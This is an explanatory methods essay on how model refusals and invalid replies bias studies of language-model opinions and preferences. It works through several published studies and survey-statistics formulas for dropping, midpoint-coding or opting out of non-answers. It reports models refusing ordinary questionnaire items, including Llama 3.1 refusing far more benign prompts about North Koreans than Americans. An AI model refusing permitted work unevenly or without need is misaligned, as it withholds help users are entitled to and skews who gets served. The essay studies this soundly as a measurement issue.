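Hung's August 2026 study of AI preferences is unusual because it sorted every reply by type before scoring it. This short, single-author project asked models about their own treatment rather than about politics or social values. Its refusal rates therefore do not predict those of an opinion poll, but they show how much a single "refusal rate" can leave out.

Hung made 11,528 calls to eight models in 102 minutes. Of these, 128 belonged to an open-ended interview that produced no scores. The other 11,400 put the study's 15 outcomes to the models in five prompt formats, which Hung calls *instruments*:

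- A forced choice asked the model to pick one of two described situations.
- A numerical ramp offered the model points for choosing an option that carried a cost, and raised the cost in numbered steps until the model stopped choosing it.
- A verbal ramp did the same with the cost described in words.
- An exchange-rate question asked how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.
- A self-prediction question asked the model which choice it was about to make.

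The table shows the results as percentages of the scored calls to each model. "Cut off" overlaps with the other columns, because a reply can hit the length limit and still contain a usable answer.

| Model | Valid | Refusal | Hedge | Deflection | Malformed | Error | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
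| GLM-5.2 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 18.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 54.3 | 5.8 | 32.4 |

Hermes, a version of Llama 3.1 that the company Nous Research trained further, gave the fewest valid answers but refused only 1.3% of the time. A study that counted every invalid reply as a refusal would rank it as refusing most often of the eight models, when it mainly failed to produce output in the required form. The length limit may not fully explain this failure, because Hung found in a pilot that cut-off replies were already off task before they reached the limit. A higher limit might therefore not have recovered an answer.

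The 14.7% of Claude's replies labelled malformed are harder to interpret because the paper does not define its labels or report checking them against human coding. These replies could include failed attempts to answer and discussions that never reached an answer.

Refusals also varied by instrument. Across all eight models, the exchange-rate question got 71.9% valid answers and 8.6% refusals, while the verbal ramp got 92.3% valid answers. Hung concludes that refusal depends on the combination of model and instrument. However, Claude produced about nine in ten of the refusals, so the evidence for this comes almost entirely from one model.

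Hung's percentages imply that Claude refused the exchange-rate question much more often than it refused the other instruments. The exchange-rate question accounted for 2,400 calls, 300 of them to Claude, and drew about 206 refusals. The other models refused only about 27 times across all the instruments, so Claude must have refused at least 179 of its 300 exchange-rate calls, or about 60%. By the same arithmetic, Claude refused no more than about 7% of the time on the other four instruments together.

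Even Claude's valid answers to the exchange-rate question contained little information, because every one that Hung could score was exactly zero. A zero counts as valid, but it might mean either that the model would give up nothing for the outcome or that it rejected the trade while still supplying a number.

Hung's main analysis divided up the variation in scores using a method that needed a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repetition. Because of the missing scores, he excluded Hermes, Claude and Llama, which left five models and 62.5% of the planned scores. He excluded Llama even though it was missing only about five of its 375 scores.

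For the remaining five models, Hung compared two sources of variation in how the models ranked the 15 outcomes. Differences between models that held across all five instruments had a variance of 0.0279. Differences between models that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963. The share that depended on the instrument was therefore

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) ≈ 0.876.

In simulated data with no real instrument effect, the same calculation gave 0.278 on average and never more than 0.442. So the format of the question strongly affected these models' apparent preferences. The result applies only to models that almost always answered, and Hung says that it depends on the exclusions. It cannot show what would have happened with Claude, the one model in the study that often refused.

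Hung first tested all eight models for refusals with 50 trial prompts each, and all eight passed by engaging with at least half. The test did not prevent the later losses. A model can engage with a question and still produce output that nobody can score, and a trial with only a few formats may miss one that triggers refusals.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of Hung's scored questions, but it refused all of Timoneda's questions on abortion when the user had revealed no view. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of the time on the European Social Survey. These figures are compatible because the subjects and prompts differ, and Timoneda counts a balanced answer that takes no position as a refusal.

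The rate of non-answers can change with the definition, even for the same replies. In Hung's data, Claude's rate is 18.4% if only refusals count, 22.0% if hedges and deflections also count, and 36.7% if every reply without a valid answer counts. A study should report the number of replies in each class so that readers can recalculate the rate under another definition.

A study should report the full prompt, including the answer options and any instruction to choose. Wang and colleagues tried four versions of the instruction, from simply asking the model to select an option to telling it to start its reply with a single letter. Five of their six models refused most often under the loosest version. A study should also report the system prompt and the length limit, since either can change the number of usable answers.

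The *number of samples* per item also affects how many items a study records as unanswered. If a model declines an item half the time, a researcher who asks once has a 50% chance of recording the item as unanswered. A researcher who asks the same model 20 times and accepts any valid answer will almost certainly record it as answered, since the chance of 20 non-answers in a row is about one in a million.

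Finally, a rate needs a *denominator*, the set of replies or items it was calculated over. In Wightman and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.7 gave non-answers in 20.8% of all replies and in 11.8% of replies to the questions that every model answered at least once, and it never answered 9.4% of question wordings. Kashif and colleagues make the related point that when a study discards refusals before scoring, readers do not know which replies its results describe unless it reports how many it removed.

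## Leaving unanswered questions out

The simplest way to handle non-answers is to discard them and average the remaining answers. Statisticians call this *complete-case analysis*. It requires no guess about how the model would have answered, and researchers can easily do it without mentioning it. Kashif and colleagues observe that researchers who audit models for bias often discard refusals before scoring and rarely treat this as a decision about what they are measuring.

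### Dropping a reply, an item or a model

A researcher who asks each item many times can drop any reply that doesn't answer it and score the model on the rest. This works if the missing answers would have resembled the ones the model gave. If the model declines an item on every attempt, it has no score for that item, and its average leaves out an item that the other averages include.

When each model's unanswered questions are left out, the models' averages cover different questions, so a difference between two models may come from the questions rather than the models. Researchers can prevent this by dropping, for every model, any question that at least one model never answers. All the models are then compared on the same questions, but each additional model can shorten the questionnaire further, and the comparison excludes every question that some model would not answer.

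A researcher can also drop a whole model, as Hung did when he left three of his eight models out of his main analysis. This keeps the questionnaire intact, but the results describe only the models that usually answer.

### How large the bias is

Suppose a questionnaire has *n* items. For item *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the model's willingness to answer, between 0 and 1, and let *y*ᵢ be its average position, including the positions it would have given when it declined. The researcher wants the full mean, mean(*y*), which is the unweighted average of *y*ᵢ over all *n* items.

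If the researcher asks every item equally often, drops the non-answers and averages everything else, each item counts in proportion to how often the model answered it. With many attempts, the result approaches

mean of the answers = (*p*₁*y*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) = mean(*py*) / mean(*p*).

The *covariance* of willingness and position measures whether the two rise and fall together across items. It is positive if the model answers more readily where its position is high, and negative if it answers more readily where its position is low:

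Cov(*p*, *y*) = mean(*py*) − mean(*p*) × mean(*y*).

Subtracting the full mean from the mean of the answers gives the bias:

bias = mean(*py*) / mean(*p*) − mean(*y*) = Cov(*p*, *y*) / mean(*p*).

*Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits Bethlehem (1988) with the link between this bias and the covariance. Survey statisticians apply this link to people who differ in how likely they are to respond. Here, it is applied to the items of a questionnaire instead.

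In the invented 60-item example, the model always answers 40 items, with a mean position of 7, and never answers the other 20, where its mean would have been 4. Its average willingness is 40/60, or 2/3, and the full mean is 6. The mean of *py* is (40 × 7 + 20 × 0) / 60, or about 4.67. The covariance is therefore 4.67 − (2/3 × 6) = 0.67. Dividing by 2/3 gives a bias of 1.0, which is the difference between the 7.0 that the researcher sees and the true mean of 6.0.

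When a model either always or never answers each item, as here, the formula reduces to something simpler:

bias = share of items missing × (mean of answered items − mean of missing items).

In the example, this is 1/3 × (7 − 4) = 1. *Role of survey response rates on valid inference* uses the absolute value of the same expression for surveys of HIV prevalence in which some people decline a test.

### When the bias is zero

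The bias is zero whenever the covariance is zero. This is the case if the model is equally likely to answer every item, even if it declines half the time. It is also the case if the model's position is the same on every item, or if its likelihood of answering is unrelated to its position. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove that the result is wrong. A low rate does limit the bias, because few answers are missing. If the model in the example had declined only one item, with the same three-point gap, the bias would have been 0.05.

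Recording why willingness to answer varies can also help. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* gives the example of people's interest in the survey's topic, which can explain part of the covariance between responding and the answer. For a language model, an obvious candidate is how contested the item is. If that fully explains the covariance, the answers are missing at random, and averaging within groups of equally contested items removes the bias, provided the model answers some items in each group.

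A researcher with repeated replies can often reduce the bias further by averaging within each item before averaging across items. Suppose the model in the example answers each contested item on one attempt in five, instead of never, and the researcher asks every item 20 times. On average, this produces 800 answers to the uncontested items and 80 to the contested ones. Pooling all 880 gives

(800 × 7 + 80 × 4) / 880 ≈ 6.7.

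Averaging within items first gives contested and uncontested items equal weight, and the result is very close to 6.0. A contested item is lost only if it gets no answer in 20 attempts, which has about a 1% chance of happening. This correction fails if the answers the model gives to an item differ from those it withholds, for example because it declines when it would have given an extreme number. It also cannot help with items the model never answers.

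### A fair comparison can still give the wrong level

Suppose a second model holds the same positions as the model in the 60-item example but answers every item. Its mean is 6.0, while the model that declines the contested items has a mean of 7.0. The two appear to disagree by one point, although their positions are the same on every item.

If the researcher drops the 20 contested items for both models, each scores 7.0. The comparison is now correct, but both scores are a point too high as estimates for the whole questionnaire. Dropping the items raises the score of the model that answered everything by a point, but doesn't change the score of the model that refused them, because they were never in its average.

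### Ten models on the European Social Survey

Wightman and colleagues dropped invalid replies and scored each question by the most frequent valid answer, so a model needed only one valid reply in 20 attempts to get a score. They then removed every question that at least one model never answered, and based most of their analysis on the rest.

The team's 47 questions came in 53 wordings because the survey tested three climate questions in three versions each. The restriction removed eight wordings and left 45. The team reports its agreement score for both sets. A model's score on the full set is presumably an average over the questions it answered. The refusal rates again include other invalid replies.

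| Model | Refusal rate, full set | Wordings never answered | Score, full set | Score, 45 common wordings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 1 | 0.607 | 0.581 | −0.026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 2 | 0.609 | 0.591 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 1 | 0.705 | 0.703 | −0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 5 | 0.746 | 0.745 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7 | 0.695 | 0.699 | +0.004 |
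| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0 | 0.632 | 0.608 | −0.024 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% | 0 | 0.634 | 0.611 | −0.023 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0 | 0.717 | 0.708 | −0.009 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2% | 0 | 0.614 | 0.584 | −0.030 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 9.5% | 0 | 0.610 | 0.581 | −0.029 |

The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models with the highest refusal rates, hardly changed. DeepSeek V4's score fell by 0.024, even though it answered every wording at least once. As in the invented comparison, this is because the restriction discarded eight of DeepSeek V4's answers but only three of Opus 4.7's. The other five removed wordings had never counted towards Opus 4.7's score.

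The number of discarded answers does not settle the matter alone. Claude Opus 4.6 lost seven answers and fell by only 0.002. A score moves far only if the model's agreement with people on the discarded questions differs from its agreement on the rest. If all wordings counted equally, which is only roughly how the team combined them, DeepSeek V4's average agreement on the eight removed wordings was

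(53 × 0.632 − 45 × 0.608) / 8 ≈ 0.77,

well above its 0.608 on the wordings that remained. The same arithmetic gives Opus 4.6 about 0.72 on the seven it lost, close to its 0.703 on the others.

The restriction also changed some comparisons between models. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 0.139 to 0.164. GPT-5.2 rose from ninth place to seventh without any change in its answers, because the scores of both versions of Mistral Medium fell more than its score did. The top six models kept their order.

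Leaving out questions lost less than leaving out models would have. Only the DeepSeek and Mistral models answered all 53 wordings, so keeping the full questionnaire would have meant excluding every model from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 never answered seven of the eight omitted wordings, but excluding it alone would have restored at most three, because Opus 4.7 never answered five. Excluding both models would have restored at least four.

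### Which questions disappeared

Wightman and colleagues report that most of the eight questions concern controversial subjects or specific institutions. Four of them, including the items on left-right placement and on exaggerated claims of sexual harassment, are also among the questions that people most often leave unanswered. The scores on the common set therefore measure agreement on a less contested questionnaire than the original.

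The team made no correction for people's missing answers either, because there were few of them.

With the eight wordings removed, Opus 4.7 still declined 11.8% of the time on the remaining 45, and Sonnet 4.5 declined 7.4% of the time, down from 19.5%. Mistral Medium's rate at high reasoning barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because its refusals were spread across the questionnaire. By the covariance formula, refusals concentrated on a few subjects, like most of Sonnet 4.5's, can distort an average a lot, while refusals spread evenly over the items have little effect.

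Some answers may well be missing because of the position they would have expressed. Wightman and colleagues say that most of the models either refused questions about gender equality and gay and lesbian people or answered in favour of equal rights, so nearly all the remaining answers are on one side. The models might have answered the refused questions the same way, but their replies do not show whether they would have.

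The team also used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the result, to test how stable the scores were. When they redrew only the survey respondents, DeepSeek V4's score on the common set stayed between 0.608 and 0.609. When they also redrew the models' replies, including refusals, the range widened to 0.594–0.650. In some redraws, one of the models had no answer left for a question, so that question was dropped for every model. The number of wordings therefore varied from 41 to 45. Most of the extra uncertainty in DeepSeek V4's score probably came from variation in its answers, since it refused only 0.2% of the time on these wordings.

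Wightman and colleagues conclude that a model's exact score means little and that the differences between groups of people are stable. Their main findings are about those differences. For example, the models agree more with richer and better-educated Europeans. But the bootstrap could only remove wordings from the 45 and never restored any of the eight, so it tests the effect of occasional refusals better than the effect of leaving out the questions that a model always refused.

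### GYROval's test of its own exclusions

*GYROval* directly tested its decision to exclude refusals. The benchmark gives 20 models 225 short scenarios (one is an accidental duplicate) and asks them to choose between two reasonable actions that express opposite values. One set of scenarios contrasts obedience with personal freedom, and the other religious with secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one designated side, and neither side is correct.

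In the main English test, 2,658 of 148,500 replies (1.8%) contained no usable choice. Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and the others were mostly blank or unreadable.

For their main result, the researchers ranked the models separately in each of four roles: advising, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf and judging someone's behaviour. They then measured how well the four rankings agreed. They did the same across seven subjects, such as family and work, and across two languages and two settings for how random the replies are. Their measure, *Kendall's W*, is 1 when the rankings are identical. For unrelated rankings, it averages 1 divided by the number of rankings compared, which is 0.25 for the four roles.

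To check the exclusions, the study replaced all 1,518 unusable replies with the most common response to the item and recalculated *W*, which changed by at most 0.0051. It also varied whether to keep the duplicate, how to average the replies, and whether to exclude scenarios with fewer than five valid replies. Across those variations, *W* for the obedience scenarios stayed between 0.716 and 0.741 when the model's role changed. Even 0.373 would have been unusually high for random rankings. The study reports that its conclusions held in all 48 specifications.

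This result supports the exclusions for *GYROval*'s own purpose, but it is little evidence about dropping refusals in general. There were few refusals, and the alternative *GYROval* tested is almost the same as dropping them. The models ran at a setting that makes their replies nearly deterministic, and the typical model made the same choice on about 99.5% of its attempts at a scenario. If a model chose option A on 28 attempts and left two blank, its share for option A is 100% whether the researchers ignore the blanks or fill them in with A.

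The check also seems to have left out the cases where dropping unanswered questions could matter most. In 38 combinations of a model and a scenario, none of the 30 attempts produced a usable choice. Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite account for 11 each, and gpt-oss-120b for the other five. These combinations make up 1,140 replies (38 × 30), exactly the difference between the 2,658 unusable replies and the 1,518 that the researchers filled in. They probably used each model's most common response to that scenario, which does not exist when the model never answered. These combinations were then missing from both versions of the analysis.

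Finally, agreement between rankings does not show that the scores are accurate. If dropping non-answers raised every model's score by the same amount, the rankings and *W* would not change. The study includes a warning that its scores shift a great deal while the rankings hold. The average share of choices on the counted side ranged from 0.573 when models acted as agents to 0.797 when they judged other people's behaviour.

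### When the refusals are the finding

In some studies, the difference researchers are looking for is in who gets refused. Kashif and colleagues audited three small open models for bias, using prompts that described Americans and North Koreans with the same mental health conditions. Half of the prompts asked how the model would feel about dealing with such a person, and half asked what someone should do in cases such as housing assistance or caregiving.

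All the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1, and none from Gemma 3 or Mistral. On the questions about feelings, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. On the questions about actions, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76.

A standard audit would discard these refusals and score the remaining text for biased content. Of Llama's replies about what to do, that would leave 27 about Americans and only two about North Koreans, with no sign in those two that 58 others had been discarded.

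Discarding refusals also changes how much each model contributes to a pooled result. On the questions about feelings, Llama wrote 40 of the 160 remaining replies about Americans (25%) but only 17 of the 137 about North Koreans (12%). Differences in style between models could therefore produce a difference between the two groups. That effect seems small here. When Llama 3.1 judged the replies, it flagged those about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as those about Americans, and leaving out Llama's own replies lowered the ratio only to 2.33.

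The team then put the refusals back and scored all the responses with seven automatic tools: two word lists, a toxic-comment classifier, and four language models used as judges. None of the tools detected the difference in refusals. The table shows the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores on the questions about feelings, for the tools whose ratios the team compared in detail.

| Tool | Refusals excluded | Refusals included |
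|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |

On three of the four tools, including refusals made the models look less biased against North Koreans. These tools usually scored polite refusals as clean because they contain no offensive language, and North Korean prompts received more refusals. On HurtLex, including refusals made the models look more biased, because its list of hurtful words includes "can", which the software found in "I can't". Without that entry, the HurtLex ratio with refusals included was 0.77.

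The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most replies of every kind. The Llama judge counted refusal itself as a harm in only 10 of the 154 refusals. It applied the same reasoning to refusals of American prompts, since it judged each reply separately. Detecting unequal refusal requires comparing the rates for the two groups, so a better judge of individual replies would not solve the problem.

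The team's phrase search first missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe in "can't", and this nearly hid the difference in refusals too. All 20 were responses to North Korean prompts about what to do. Before the correction, the search found 38 refusals of North Korean prompts and 33 of American ones, a ratio of 1.15 instead of 1.76. Without the correction, the 20 missed refusals would also have stayed in the data as ordinary answers.

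Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the remaining replies. Their study cannot establish how common the problem is, because they tested only three small models and only one refused. The refusals may have had more to do with sanctions on North Korea than with prejudice against its people.

If a model gives its view of one political party but declines to give its view of another, an opinion survey that averages only the answered questions will not show that difference.

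### The case for dropping

Dropping unanswered questions has one clear advantage over filling in a number, since it invents no answers. Kashif and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that a scoring tool returns noise when given a two-word non-answer. *GYROval* also warns against treating a refusal as evidence of values, because regulation and company safety policies partly determine when a model refuses.

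The argument for leaving unanswered questions out is stronger if the model has no position on them. Kroh's point about human "don't knows" then applies, and no true score is missing. In the 60-item example, 7.0 would be the correct average of the model's positions, and 6.0 would not correspond to anything. Even if the model does have positions on the questions it declines, a researcher studying what opinions users encounter might prefer 7.0, because users never see the withheld answers. The refusal rate should still be reported with it, since 7.0 alone suggests that the model takes positions on all 60 items.

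A National Academies report on surveys of people cites evidence that extraordinary efforts to get responses from reluctant people may increase the bias of some estimates. The same trade-off arises whenever a researcher presses for an answer, including from a language model.

The harm from dropping unanswered questions depends on how many answers are missing and how different they would have been. Suppose the missing answers would have averaged five points away from the given ones on a scale from 0 to 10, a very large difference. Discarding them would shift the pooled average by only 0.04 at Mistral Large's refusal rate of 0.8%, but by about 1.0 at Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 20.8%. Dropping is therefore a reasonable default for a model that almost always answers. For a model that declines a fifth of the time, the researcher needs some reason to think that the refusals are unrelated to the position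 the model would have taken, which is harder to believe when they are concentrated on contested subjects.

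## Scoring a non-answer as neutral

A researcher can use *midpoint coding*, which gives each of the 20 declined items the middle value of the scale instead of dropping it. This keeps every question and every model in the analysis, so all the averages cover the same questionnaire, but it means the researcher has supplied a third of the model's answers.

### How refusals pull a score towards the centre

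Let *r* be the share of items without an answer, *m* the mean of the answered items and *c* the midpoint of the scale. Then

coded mean = (1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × *c* = *c* + (1 − *r*)(*m* − *c*).

As the second form shows, midpoint coding reduces the model's distance from the centre by the share of items it declined. In the 60-item example, *r* is 1/3, *m* is 7 and *c* is 5, so the coded mean is 5 + 2/3 × 2, or about 6.33.

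That is closer to the full mean of 6.0 than the 7.0 that comes from dropping the items, but only because the missing answers would have averaged 4, which is nearer to 5 than to 7. The error of midpoint coding is

*r* × (*c* − mean of missing answers),

here 1/3 × (5 − 4), or 0.33. If the missing answers would have averaged 9, the full mean would be 7.67. Midpoint coding would still give 6.33, and dropping the items would do better. The replies themselves do not show which of these cases applies.

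Suppose two models answer 8 on every item they don't decline, but one declines 10% of the items and the other declines 50%. Dropping the non-answers gives both models an average of 8.0. Midpoint coding gives the first model 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7 and the second 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. The second model looks more moderate, even though its answers are the same as the first's. It also gets the same score as a model that answers every item and averages 6.5.

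The same thing can happen to one model under two prompts. If a firmer instruction cuts its refusal rate from 50% to 10%, its coded mean rises from 6.5 to 7.7, and a reader could easily mistake this for a change of opinion.

Midpoint coding also shrinks differences between groups. Suppose a model's answers average 3 for liberal users and 7 for conservative users, and it declines 60% of the time with both. If refusals are coded as 5, the means become 4.2 and 5.8, and the gap falls from 4 points to 1.6. If the refusal rate for conservatives rises to 90% while the rate for liberals stays at 60%, the conservative mean falls to 5.2 and the gap to 1.0. When refusal rates differ, midpoint coding can also create a gap between groups that get the same answers whenever the model does answer.

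Midpoint coding also makes the result look more certain than it is. The usual standard error is calculated as if each 5 that the researcher fills in were an observed answer, when it is only an assumption. Because these 5s are identical, they also usually reduce the spread of the data.

### What people mean by a middle answer

A person who does not pick a side may hold a moderate view, for example that taxes on the rich are about right. They may also be indifferent to the outcome, have no view, or have a view but decline to tell the interviewer. Midpoint coding gives all four the same score, though only the moderate view clearly belongs at the middle of the scale.

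Human surveys have a similar problem even when respondents choose the middle option themselves. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) used face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain. Each person answered one question, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, on a five-point scale with a "neither/nor" option in the middle. The printed card did not list "don't know", but interviewers recorded it if someone volunteered it.

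The interviewers then asked everyone who had chosen "neither/nor" what they meant. Only 16% on the Commission, 13% on nanotechnology and 25% on modified food said they had an opinion "right in the middle". Most said they had no opinion, and some chose neither explanation and answered in their own words. After sorting these replies, the team classified between 69% and 84% of the middle answers as hidden "don't knows", depending on the question.

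Sturgis and colleagues think that many people choose the middle to avoid admitting ignorance. In support, they found that people with a hidden "don't know" claimed more interest in the subject than people who said "don't know" at once. On the Commission, 46% of the first group were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of the second. The team deliberately chose obscure subjects, so hidden "don't knows" would probably be less common on a familiar issue such as abortion.

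The coding also affected comparisons between groups. Men appeared significantly more satisfied with the Commission than women when the hidden "don't knows" were left in the middle category, but not after the team removed them. Part of that change came from the sample shrinking from 735 people to 479.

*Adolescents' midpoint responses on Likert-type scale items* (Raaijmakers, Van Hoof and colleagues, 2000) supports the same conclusion. The researchers put political statements to the same young people in the Netherlands twice, three years apart. Respondents moved from "don't know" to the middle option more often than chance would predict, and from the middle option to "don't know" less often than chance would predict. The team concludes that for many young people the middle option meant "undecided", a stage between having no opinion and forming one.

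Even a real middle answer may not belong halfway along the scale. *When middle really means 'top' or 'bottom'* (2015) found that, on many items in a personality questionnaire, choosing the middle option indicated more of the trait than choosing the supposedly highest option.

An average near the centre can also hide strong answers in opposite directions. An earlier study by the *GYROval* team found that YandexGPT and GigaChat chose individualist options in some scenarios and collectivist ones in others. *GYROval* cautions that a mean can make a volatile model like this look moderate. When refusals are also scored at the midpoint, a reader who sees only the average cannot tell how much of it comes from refusals and how much from opposing answers.

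### Tests with no middle option

The Political Compass Test offers four options for each proposition. If a researcher scores them from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree", the midpoint is 1.5, which matches none of the options. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, three GPT versions answered none of the propositions. Midpoint coding would give each of them 1.5 on every proposition, and so a complete set of scores without a single answer. The position of this profile on the test's two axes would depend on how the test weights each proposition.

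A researcher who enters the answers into the test's own form cannot enter 1.5 and has to choose "agree" or "disagree". Choosing at random gives 1.5 on average but adds noise, so two researchers with the same replies could report different scores.

Research on people does not establish which side a neutral respondent would choose. Sturgis and colleagues review experiments that removed the middle option from survey questions. Schuman and Presser found that this hardly changed the balance between the remaining options, which suggests that people in the middle divided between them in about the same proportions as other respondents. Other experiments found that the balance shifted, but in no consistent direction.

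A different approach is to fill in the most common answer to the item, as *GYROval* did in a check on its results. Suppose a model answers a two-option item 30 times, choosing A 16 times, choosing B four times and leaving ten replies blank. The share for A is then:

- 80% if the researcher drops the blanks (16 out of 20);
- 70% if each blank counts as half a choice of A, the equivalent of midpoint coding (21 out of 30);
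- 87% if each blank counts as A, the model's most common answer (26 out of 30).

Replacing a model's non-answers with its own most common answer exaggerates its lean, while scoring them at the midpoint understates it. If the model never answers the item, the researcher would have to use the most common answer from other models. That pulls the refusing model's score towards the typical model's rather than towards the centre of the scale. If the other models all lean the same way, the refusing model appears to share their lean.

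### Offering the model a way to opt out

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by listing "no opinion" or "prefer not to answer" among the options. Wachter and colleagues argue that a middle category such as "maybe" is no substitute, because research on people shows that its meaning is ambiguous. A separate option lets the model decline in a form that is easy to count, and makes a choice of "neutral" more likely to mean neutral.

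Survey researchers disagree about whether "no opinion" options improve the data. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had the least education, if the question came late in the survey, or if they answered secretly instead of aloud. Leaving the option out did not make people's answers less consistent over time. Krosnick and colleagues conclude that offering it may keep surveys from recording opinions that people do have. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) calls for reassessing that conclusion, which rests on interviews from around 1990.

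Offering an explicit opt-out also does not necessarily remove non-answers from the middle category. In a second experiment, Sturgis and colleagues printed "don't know" on the card for a random half of 2,084 respondents. On the question about the Commission, the option raised "don't know" answers from 24% to 31%, but "neither/nor" answers barely changed, from 24.7% to 23.9%. The extra "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. On modified food, the option made almost no difference to either kind of answer.

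Unlike a human respondent, a language model has no embarrassment to avoid or interview to finish. But an option labelled "Refused" could make declining easier for a model trained to avoid opinions, even on questions it would otherwise have answered. Wachter and colleagues noted in 2025 that Röttger and colleagues had not tested a forced scale that includes "I choose not to answer".

### Ten models with a "Refused" option

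In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) gave ten models an opt-out on every question. Their questionnaire covers 20 topics, with 12 to 38 questions on each. Fourteen of the topics have two opposing views, such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life" on abortion. For these topics, the five ordinary options are scored from −1 to 1, with "Neutral" at 0. A sixth option, "Refused", has no assigned value.

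The team asked each question five times with each of three prompts. They asked the model to give a letter and no explanation (*direct*), to reason before answering (*reasoning*), or to reconsider its earlier answer (*self-reflection*).

Refusal rates varied widely by model and topic. Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever refused, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 99% of the time on competition and cooperation but only 9% of the time on abortion. The table shows how much the treatment of refusals affects the abortion scores, where negative numbers are pro-choice. The last column multiplies the two before it, which is equivalent to scoring every refusal as 0.

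| Model | Share answered | Mean of answers | Mean with refusals scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9% | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| Mistral Large | 37% | −0.89 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | −0.88 | −0.21 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 91% | −0.44 | −0.40 |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 94% | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90% | −0.19 | −0.17 |

GPT-4 Turbo is the most pro-choice of the ten models when only its answers are scored, and the closest to neutral when refusals count as 0. Neither score is a good estimate of its position, because the first is based on about nine replies out of 100 and the second mostly reflects how often it refused.

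Kour and colleagues treat refusals in two ways. To measure *reliability*, meaning how similar a model's five answers to a question are, they place "Refused" off the scale, half a unit to the side of "Neutral" and about 1.12 units from either extreme. A model that alternates between refusing and choosing "Neutral" therefore loses some reliability, which fits the team's view that the two responses convey different intentions.

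For their *non-neutrality index*, however, they score a refusal as 0, the same as "Neutral". The index is the average strength of a model's replies, ignoring which side they take. With refusals at 0, it is therefore

index = share answered × average strength of the answers.

GPT-4 Turbo and the small Llama 3.2 3B both score 0.43 under the direct prompt, but GPT-4 Turbo appears to have taken much stronger positions when it answered. Its refusals, scored as neutral, lowered its score. Averaged over topics, GPT-4 Turbo answered about 59% of the time and Llama about 99%. If those shares come from the direct prompt, as seems likely, the average strength is about 0.72 for GPT-4 Turbo's answers and 0.44 for Llama's.

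The same problem complicates the study's finding about reasoning. GPT-4o's index rose from 0.45 under the direct prompt to 0.64 under the reasoning prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 0.43 to 0.57. Kour and colleagues also report that the GPT models refused substantially less often when they reasoned first, so the index alone doesn't show whether their opinions became stronger or they gave them more often. If GPT-4 Turbo had stopped refusing altogether, an index of 0.57 would mean that its answers had become milder, down from 0.72.

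The team also scored refusals as 0 when measuring how far apart two models are, so two models that decline the same question count as agreeing on it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o refused most often under the direct prompt, and shared refusals may explain part of the close similarity the study reports between them.

### The wording of the opt-out

The study's prompt includes an instruction to choose the designated refusal option if the model refuses to answer, followed by an example. The example question is whether governments should ban social media for minors. Its options are "Yes", "No", "Unsure" and "No opinion", with "No opinion" as the refusal. In the reasoning version, the sample explanation is a lack of information. The prompt therefore illustrates "Refused" with having no opinion and not knowing enough, neither of which is the same as declining to share one's opinion.

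A shorter questionnaire in the same study asked the models directly which of two perspectives they aligned with and called the opt-out "Prefer not to answer". The models scored as more neutral on it than on the full questionnaire. Kour and colleagues interpret this as models underestimating their own bias. But the question, the number of options and the name of the opt-out all changed, so the wording could explain some of the difference. Every question in the study had an opt-out, so the results can't show what the models would have answered without one.

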